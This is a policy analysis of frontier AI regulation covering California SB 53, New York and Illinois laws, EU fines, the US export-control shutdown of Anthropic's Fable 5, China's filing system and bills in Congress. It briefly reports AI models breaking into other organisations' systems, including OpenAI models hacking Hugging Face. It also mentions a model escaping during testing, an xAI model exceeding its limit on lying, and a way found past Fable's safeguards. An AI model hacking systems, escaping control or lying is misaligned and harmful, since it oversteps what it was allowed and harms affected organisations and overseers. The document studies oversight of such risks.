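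Anthropic says its compliance framework is for SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. Anthropic also writes in the current version of the policy that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and not expand it to cover every legal obligation.

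The two documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. In the voluntary policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The definition in SB 53 could also cover a far less severe incident, such as one that injured 60 people. A single document would have to use its central term in two senses, so Anthropic had a sensible reason to write a separate one.

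This explains why there are two documents, but not why the legal one has weaker safeguards. Anthropic could have put its promises about filters and security in both. One likely reason is liability, though Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not mention it. When Anthropic ran a round of evaluations late, as it reported in 2024, the only consequence was some embarrassment. The same lapse under a framework published to comply with SB 53 could violate state law. Most company lawyers would advise leaving such deadlines out, and Gallagher expects other developers to minimise their commitments in the same way. OpenAI also keeps its legal and voluntary frameworks separate.

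In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Less than two months after the law took effect, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge was in the voluntary policy, so on Anthropic's reading SB 53 didn't require the company to justify the change, but it publicly explained its reasons anyway.

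Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a new version and a justification within 30 days. The state has no power to reject a justification it finds unconvincing. The law might have made Anthropic think harder about dropping the pledge, and the attorney general could have enforced the pledge until Anthropic removed it. But the word "quietly" in Anthropic's statement is important, because SB 53 can't stop a company from abandoning a commitment openly.

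SB 53 may still apply to the voluntary policy in part. Its ban on false statements covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to follow its voluntary policy when it knew that it didn't, California might have a case. A lawyer could also argue that the policy is a "frontier AI framework", since the law defines that term as documented procedures for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's separate definition of catastrophic risk would make this argument harder to win.

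### Who else could write the standard

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, thinks SB 53's lack of detail may be a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best, so technologists should lead. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, companies could be forced to keep running them long after they stopped measuring anything useful.

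New York's experience supports Ball's argument. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a rule for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lawmakers probably added it because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a powerful model that was reportedly cheap to train. CSIS points out that the rule would not have covered an equally powerful small model made by any other method. Lawmakers removed the rule from the final text.

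The episode shows that legislators should be careful about writing technical details into law, though not that each company should choose those details for itself. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers are the wrong people to write technical standards, but argues that the disputed releases by xAI, Google and OpenAI show what happens when companies write them.

One alternative is the way the United States sets accounting rules. A nonprofit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules that public companies use to report their finances, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The board has the expertise that a legislature lacks and can revise a rule without waiting for a new law. Companies lobby the board, but they can't choose their own definition of profit for their accounts.

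Gallagher thinks such a body is necessary even if outside audits become routine, because an auditor can only check a company against the standard the auditor is given. Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, since in Gallagher's view the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. The Illinois audits will have the same limitation. They should show whether a developer follows the policies it wrote, and may reveal weak internal controls, but they won't make the developer write stronger policies.

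The main difficulty is that accountants had long-established practices to turn into rules, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to measure basic things. A new board would have to begin with modest questions, such as what baseline to use when testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Companies now use different baselines. Choosing one for everyone would make their results easier to compare, and it wouldn't require the board to predict where the technology is going.

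Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, with advice from companies and others. The code specifies much more about what a framework should contain than SB 53 does, but signers still decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the most important part of the standard.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different system, called regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to work out the technical methods for achieving them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes. Competition should encourage regulators to find better and cheaper tests, while elected officials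 would keep control of the goals.

Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to be generous. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking the regulators' results, but AI catastrophes are so rare that a careless regulator could look as good as a careful one for years. The government would need to judge regulators by something that happens more often, such as testers getting past a model's safeguards. It would also need enough expertise of its own to tell whether the regulators were measuring this honestly.

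Some of Anthropic's own proposals would reduce a developer's power to judge itself. Its voluntary policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) went further in June, proposing that developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company has used such positions before to distinguish itself from competitors that lobby against oversight. The proposal would still bind both Anthropic and its competitors, which its voluntary policy cannot do.

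CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted laws based on "independent verification organizations", a model related to licensed private regulation. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, includes the same model and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

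## What fines can deter

The laws on frontier AI rely mainly on fines, and the amounts vary widely. A hypothetical company with revenue of $50 billion a year could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU and up to $1 million for a single violation in California. The last column of the table shows how long the company would take to earn each amount.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who pursues it | Time to earn it |
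|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI rules | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | 10 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, in court | 10 minutes, then half an hour |
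| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in New York | Attorney general, in court | As in New York |

### What each authority can punish

The European Commission alone enforces the EU's general-purpose AI rules, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict a model's access to the European market. The European Commission's *Article 101*, an online copy of the AI Act's clause on fines for general-purpose AI, lets the Commission fine a company for breaking the rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure the Commission requested, or refusing access to a model. In each case the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

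Some of these breaches are much easier to prove than others. The Commission can show that a company ignored a letter with little more than the letter itself, but to show that a company managed a risk badly, it would need experts to argue about what the company should have foreseen.

The law firm Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* explains that the 3% cap applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so a breach involving a single Gemini model could in theory cost the company more than $12 billion. In calculating a fine for xAI, the Commission could include the revenue its owner, SpaceX, earns from rockets and satellites.

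The three American laws penalize a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or departs from its own framework. Illinois adds a penalty for skipping the annual audit. The amounts in the Illinois law as signed match New York's, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Senate's text of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without filing an ownership statement. Over a year that would total $365,000, or about four minutes' revenue for the imaginary company.

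SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause in AGORA's copy covers only developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up that lied about its model's dangers would break the law without risking a fine under it. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so companies with turnover below €500 million can lose a larger share of it than bigger ones. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could lose 30%.

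Lawmakers in California and New York reduced the maximum fines as they amended their bills. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York also cut its maximums by nine tenths. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

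This hardly matters for the imaginary company, because even $30 million is only about five hours of its revenue. But for a developer that had just passed the $500 million revenue test, the same fine would have been 6% of revenue, twice the EU's percentage. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, instead tied the penalty to the cost of the computing power used for training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the penalty at up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion training run.

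### Enforcement so far

Neither the Commission nor California had announced a fine under these laws by early December 2026.

The EU has so far only requested information. OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered documents about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, which relayed a Euronews report in October. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

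In September, the Midas Project, a campaign group, argued that OpenAI might have violated California's SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group's complaint is an allegation, and only the attorney general can ask a court for the penalty.

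The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. He subpoenaed the company at the end of September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued it in mid-November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also calls the company a "public nuisance", as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

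Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. A state can bring this claim without any law on AI, and SB 53 expressly leaves older duties and remedies in place. A developer that fully complied with SB 53 could still lose such a case.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning about penalties in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of paying the fine, multiplied by its size, is greater than the gain from breaking the rule:

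chance of penalty × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose the imaginary company can gain $1 billion by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model early. If the model would raise the company's revenue by 10%, or $5 billion a year, releasing it 73 days early would bring in an extra $1 billion, before the cost of running it.

The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion deters this breach only if the chance of paying it is above two thirds. The $1 million fine cannot deter it, because even a company certain to pay it would lose only a thousandth of its gain. California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations for its fines to match the gain. New York, which sets higher fines for repeat violations, would have to prove 334.

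Two thirds would be hard for a regulator to achieve, because it would have to detect and prove most breaches of this kind and impose the maximum fine every time. The Commission can't simply choose the maximum, since it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce, cancel or increase the fine.

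Europe's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but when Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, a record at the time, that was only about 1% of Meta's turnover. If the Commission also stopped at a quarter of its maximum, the imaginary company would pay $375 million. If releasing early were worth $1 billion, the company would still gain more than it paid, even if the Commission were certain to catch it.

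The formula also favours companies that are growing fast, because the EU calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover. If a company earned $15 billion last year and $50 billion this year, its maximum fine is $450 million, or just over three days of its current revenue. Google and Meta benefit less because their large older businesses already count towards their turnover.

The size of a fine can also affect the chance that a company has to pay it. A case against a frontier developer would need technical experts and months of lawyers' time, which could easily cost a state more than the $1 million it might win. An attorney general with limited staff could reasonably assign them to other cases. A $1.5 billion fine is worth a regulator's effort, but it gives the company reason to fight for years, and the delay reduces what the fine costs in today's money.

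A company can't be fined under a law that doesn't cover what it did. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, called a mistake. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption protects companies when a model escapes during testing.

A $1 million fine can still enforce duties that cost little to meet. Most of what SB 53 requires is paperwork, and writing a risk summary or reporting an incident should usually cost far less than $1 million, so the fine gives a careless company enough reason to file on time. But it is much too small to ensure honesty when an honest document would delay a valuable release, and those are the documents the public most needs. The Illinois audit may fall in between. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million,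 a company could save money by skipping it once, but probably not by skipping it every year at $3 million each time.

Becker's rule is a simplification. Large companies obey many laws without working out the odds, because their lawyers tell them to and their staff expect it. The rule can also overstate how much a fine deters, since shareholders pay the fine while an executive may get the credit for an early release.

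### Costs beyond the fine

The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale could hurt a company much more than a fine. If the EU accounts for a fifth of the imaginary company's revenue, or $10 billion a year, 55 days without European sales would cost as much as the maximum fine. Withdrawal also stops the company from profiting further in Europe from a model it released too early.

If a breach has a 20% chance of being punished, the maximum fine alone has an expected cost of $300 million, too little to deter a $1 billion gain. Adding six months without European sales raises the expected cost to $1.3 billion, which is enough. The Commission would hesitate to suspend sales, since European businesses would lose a tool they depend on. But governments do sometimes cut off access. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the United States used export controls to block foreigners from two Anthropic models.

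Older consumer law can also turn small penalties into large ones by counting many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted misleading leaflets and other marketing materials separately, for a total of more than 200,000 violations. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. A court might treat a missing risk assessment as one violation, however long it stayed missing, or as a new violation each day. Even with daily counting, a company would need almost three years to reach $1 billion in penalties.

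Private lawsuits add some pressure, though mostly outside the new laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over breaches of their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California has no such express bar, but only its attorney general can seek the civil penalty. California's law does let safety staff sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. People harmed by a model can sue under older law everywhere, but they have to show that the developer was responsible. New York's act, as published by the State Senate, preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, such as a criminal who misused the model.

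The evidence on reputation is mixed. xAI released a coding model that exceeded its own published limit on lying, and the bad publicity did not stop the release. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models hacked Hugging Face. Embarrassment probably played some part, but a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request may have done the company little harm.

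Losing staff might deter a developer more than any of these fines. After OpenAI's board fired the chief executive in 2023, most employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and the company reinstated him within days. A contested fine can take years to collect. But those employees were not objecting to a dangerous model, and staff who own shares may benefit from an early release.

Lawsuits and fines deter least where the possible harm is greatest, because a company can't lose more than it has. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose everything if it had to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, and it would lose no more if the catastrophe cost $10 trillion.

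## When governments block or delay a release

A government that can stop a release doesn't have to rely on the threat of a penalty afterwards. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter, although no American law sets up a process for approving or recalling AI models. China has had such a process since 2023, but it mainly tests the content of a model's answers.

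### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organisations. This helped motivate the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, and the final version allows 30 days.

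Under the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The voluntary review takes place before developers give such a model to "other trusted partners", whom they can choose with officials. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. Under a separate clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

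Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials had already asked the company to pause the release, without success, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

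On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had taken it down.

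Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 organisations, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

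OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A source told Axios that the administration had given the release a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but declined to publish it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic,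 Google and Meta, agreed to the framework.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law to obtain the AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the Trump administration in September. But around the end of October, the White House declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

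### What export control law can reach

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The department normally writes a public rule, but it can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

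Nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things such a control might cover.

| What the control covers | Whom it would affect | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself |
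| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, because "technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because the user never receives the technology |

The directive covered any use of the running model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote access to software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access within those rules, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had the power.

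The government's best reply is probably that a foreign developer can acquire some of the technology through distillation, without seeing the weights. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, notes that the deemed export rule excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Also, one of the clauses Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and it is hard to see how that clause justifies cutting off Canadian civilians.

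Even if a court accepted the government's reading, export controls would miss much of the danger. The directive did not forbid Americans to use Fable, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing loss of control, because they do not stop a company's American staff from training a dangerous model or using one internally.

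A company also has little chance of a quick appeal. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had no authority to issue the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, before their legality was settled, and the case was no longer urgent.

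### The case for stopping Fable

The directive came after Amazon researchers found and reported a way past some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort.

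The government's concern was reasonable in principle. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using Fable in the same way. If those safeguards had failed completely, a public rule would have come much too late. Amazon was also a credible source because it invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, which gave it reason not to damage the company without good cause.

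Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the directive did not deprive foreign attackers of any capability the report had demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claims are specific enough for others to check. Sacks's public account had much less technical detail.

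The intervention led Anthropic to work with the government on training a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more coding requests that are harmless. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge overseers by how many decisions change after a challenge, and by that measure the government had some success. It might have got the same filter without shutting down both models worldwide, but Anthropic's earlier refusal to pause makes that uncertain.

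An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order was a contested safety intervention that used the wrong tool, and that it singled out foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available. This seems the most plausible reading. Even Adam Conner, one of the administration's sharpest critics, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

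### Licensing without a licence

Conner, of the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime but that together the steps amount to one. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, came to the same conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements for getting a licence.

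The White House is right that no law requires companies to get its permission to release a model. But Anthropic rejected a request to pause and soon lost access to its market, while OpenAI accepted a request and launched 13 days after its preview began. Two cases in one month are thin evidence of a settled system, but they are enough that a company's lawyers would probably advise against releasing a powerful model over the government's objections. Since August, outsiders have had no reliable way to tell which releases went through the review unless the companies disclose it.

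The framework may amount to licensing, but it excludes open models, according to Axios' sources. Those releases are the hardest to reverse, because nobody can switch off an open model the way Anthropic switched off Fable.

The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner gives two hypothetical examples. The White House could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family had invested. No evidence has emerged that either has happened. But the Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions.

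Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies that the White House didn't invite to the August meeting still didn't know what the framework contained. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. A start-up can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what would trigger one.

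The government has good reason to keep its cyber test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass the tests, and attackers might learn which abilities worried officials most. Those reasons don't justify hiding the deadlines, the list of officials who decide, or what a company can do if it disagrees. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

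It isn't clear who has the final say, so a company that wanted to contest a decision would first have to find out which official had made it. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, although the June order gives his department only a consultative role. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

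### The Pentagon as customer

The federal government also buys AI, and it was already in a contract dispute with Anthropic. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, as the Brennan Center reports, but the two sides were still in court in June.

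So within four months, one part of the government punished Anthropic for limiting its models too much, and another for limiting them too little. The two positions are compatible, since a state may want a powerful tool for itself and also want to keep it from others. On 5 June, a week before the directive, Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a developer that depends on the government's goodwill to release a model will find it harder to refuse a contract term the government wants.

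Some people suspected that the directive was revenge, but on balance the evidence for that is weak. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did celebrate it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. However, officials soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. Without a published standard, neither the government nor Anthropic could show whether Anthropic had been treated like any other developer.

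The terms that ended the dispute also mixed the government's roles as regulator and customer. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, according to DW. The company's published commitments included early access to its models and safeguards, which a regulator needs. They also included dedicated teams for "shared government priorities" and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. A customer would normally expect to pay for some of that.

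### China's filing system

In China, officials routinely decide whether a chatbot can launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public. The developer has to go through five steps.

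1. It assesses its training data, its safeguards and the model's answers against a technical standard, or hires an outside body to do so.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves. They can ask for changes.
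4. The provincial office passes the application to the national office for a further review.
5. If the national office accepts the filing, the service receives a number, which the company must display, and can open to the public.

Chinese law calls the main procedure a filing rather than a licence, but a company can't lawfully launch a service without it. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after it had approval. The process is slow, but the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. An app that only connects users to a model that has already passed goes through a shorter registration.

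The tests mostly concern content. The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024 that became the model for a national standard, lists 31 risks. Eight involve breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, violations of business ethics and infringements of privacy. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

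Some of these categories, such as terrorism and threats to national security, overlap with severe risks. The document also told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. But it set no test for those abilities, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how much it helped a novice make a pathogen. The 90% pass mark also makes little sense for the worst harms, because if a model gave usable instructions for a weapon in one answer out of ten, an attacker could get them by asking repeatedly.

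The system also covers only services offered to the public in China. A developer can use a model internally without filing it, and in practice Chinese companies post model weights online for anyone worldwide to download. China and the United States therefore have the same large gap in their oversight of open models.

The filing system helps explain why leading Chinese companies publish few safety frameworks. They make their safety case to officials in documents that the public doesn't see, and no Chinese law requires a public framework, as California's SB 53 does. The state also rewards companies far more directly for being careful about political content than about catastrophic risk. DeepSeek's failing grade in the AI Safety Index partly reflects this lack of published evidence.

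The Cyberspace Administration's existing procedure lacks tests for frontier risks, but not because those risks are unknown in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a detailed framework for them in July 2025, with thresholds for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Any Chinese developer could adopt it. The Cyberspace Administration could also add tests for those risks to its procedure, which would be easier than creating a new power to stop releases.

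### Three bills in Congress

American critics of the June directive mostly want a law that gives the government a similar power under clear rules. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic called for a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process for blocking unsafe models. Two days earlier, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing by outside experts (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the June order already contains the basic structure of a workable system, but that Trump failed to make it mandatory.

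Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were then negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models, and none would override stronger state laws.

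| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what finding | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The new regulator | That the model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | The new regulator | None needed to hold back an advanced model, which can't launch without approval | Approval before release |
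| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | The new regulator | That the model is dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would change what happens when officials are slow or unsure. An understaffed regulator would delay even safe releases if models must wait for its approval, but would let models through if it has to find a danger before it can block them. Requiring approval is safer if a bad release could do irreversible harm, but it also gives officials more opportunity to favour one company over another.

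Without binding standards, the FRONTIER Act might not fully resolve Ball's complaint that developers can't know what they have to do. Much would depend on whether the regulator published its evaluation methods and applied them consistently. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest beyond export controls, because evaluators inside a company could examine a model long before its release. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and about four months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the unpublished framework.

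A company would have a better chance of appealing a block imposed under an ordinary statute. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, and a judge can overturn it as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. A company whose model was blocked would have that right unless Congress removed it, as it did for export controls. Conner wants any new power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The time limit may matter most, because a court case can outlast a model's commercial life. A block that expired after a few weeks unless the regulator proved its case would protect a company better than the chance of winning in court two years later.

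All three proposals would put the regulator in the department that sent the June letter, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. A law could require that secretary to publish evidence and give reasons, but it would not make the regulator independent unless Congress also protected the regulator's head from dismissal. The sponsors have little time to settle this, because any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

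## What outside evaluators, auditors and regulators can see

A regulator that can block a model still needs to know what the model can do, and nearly all of that information comes from inside the company. It reaches outsiders through five main channels.

| Channel | What the checker gets | Who pays | Who may publish | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model reports | Whatever the company includes | The company | The company | None |
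| Tests by the UK and US government bodies | Early use of the model, if the company agrees | Taxpayers | The test body, within its agreement with the company | None in law |
| Reviews by private evaluators | Some internal data, documents and interviews, and sometimes unreleased models | The evaluator's funders or the company | The evaluator, after the company's redactions | None |
| Audits | Records of whether the company followed a standard | The company | Varies; under the White House accord, reports go to the board | None |
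| Mandatory incident reports | The company's account of what went wrong | The company | The agency, mostly in summary | The EU's AI Office can restrict a model; California and New York rely on fines |

### What companies publish

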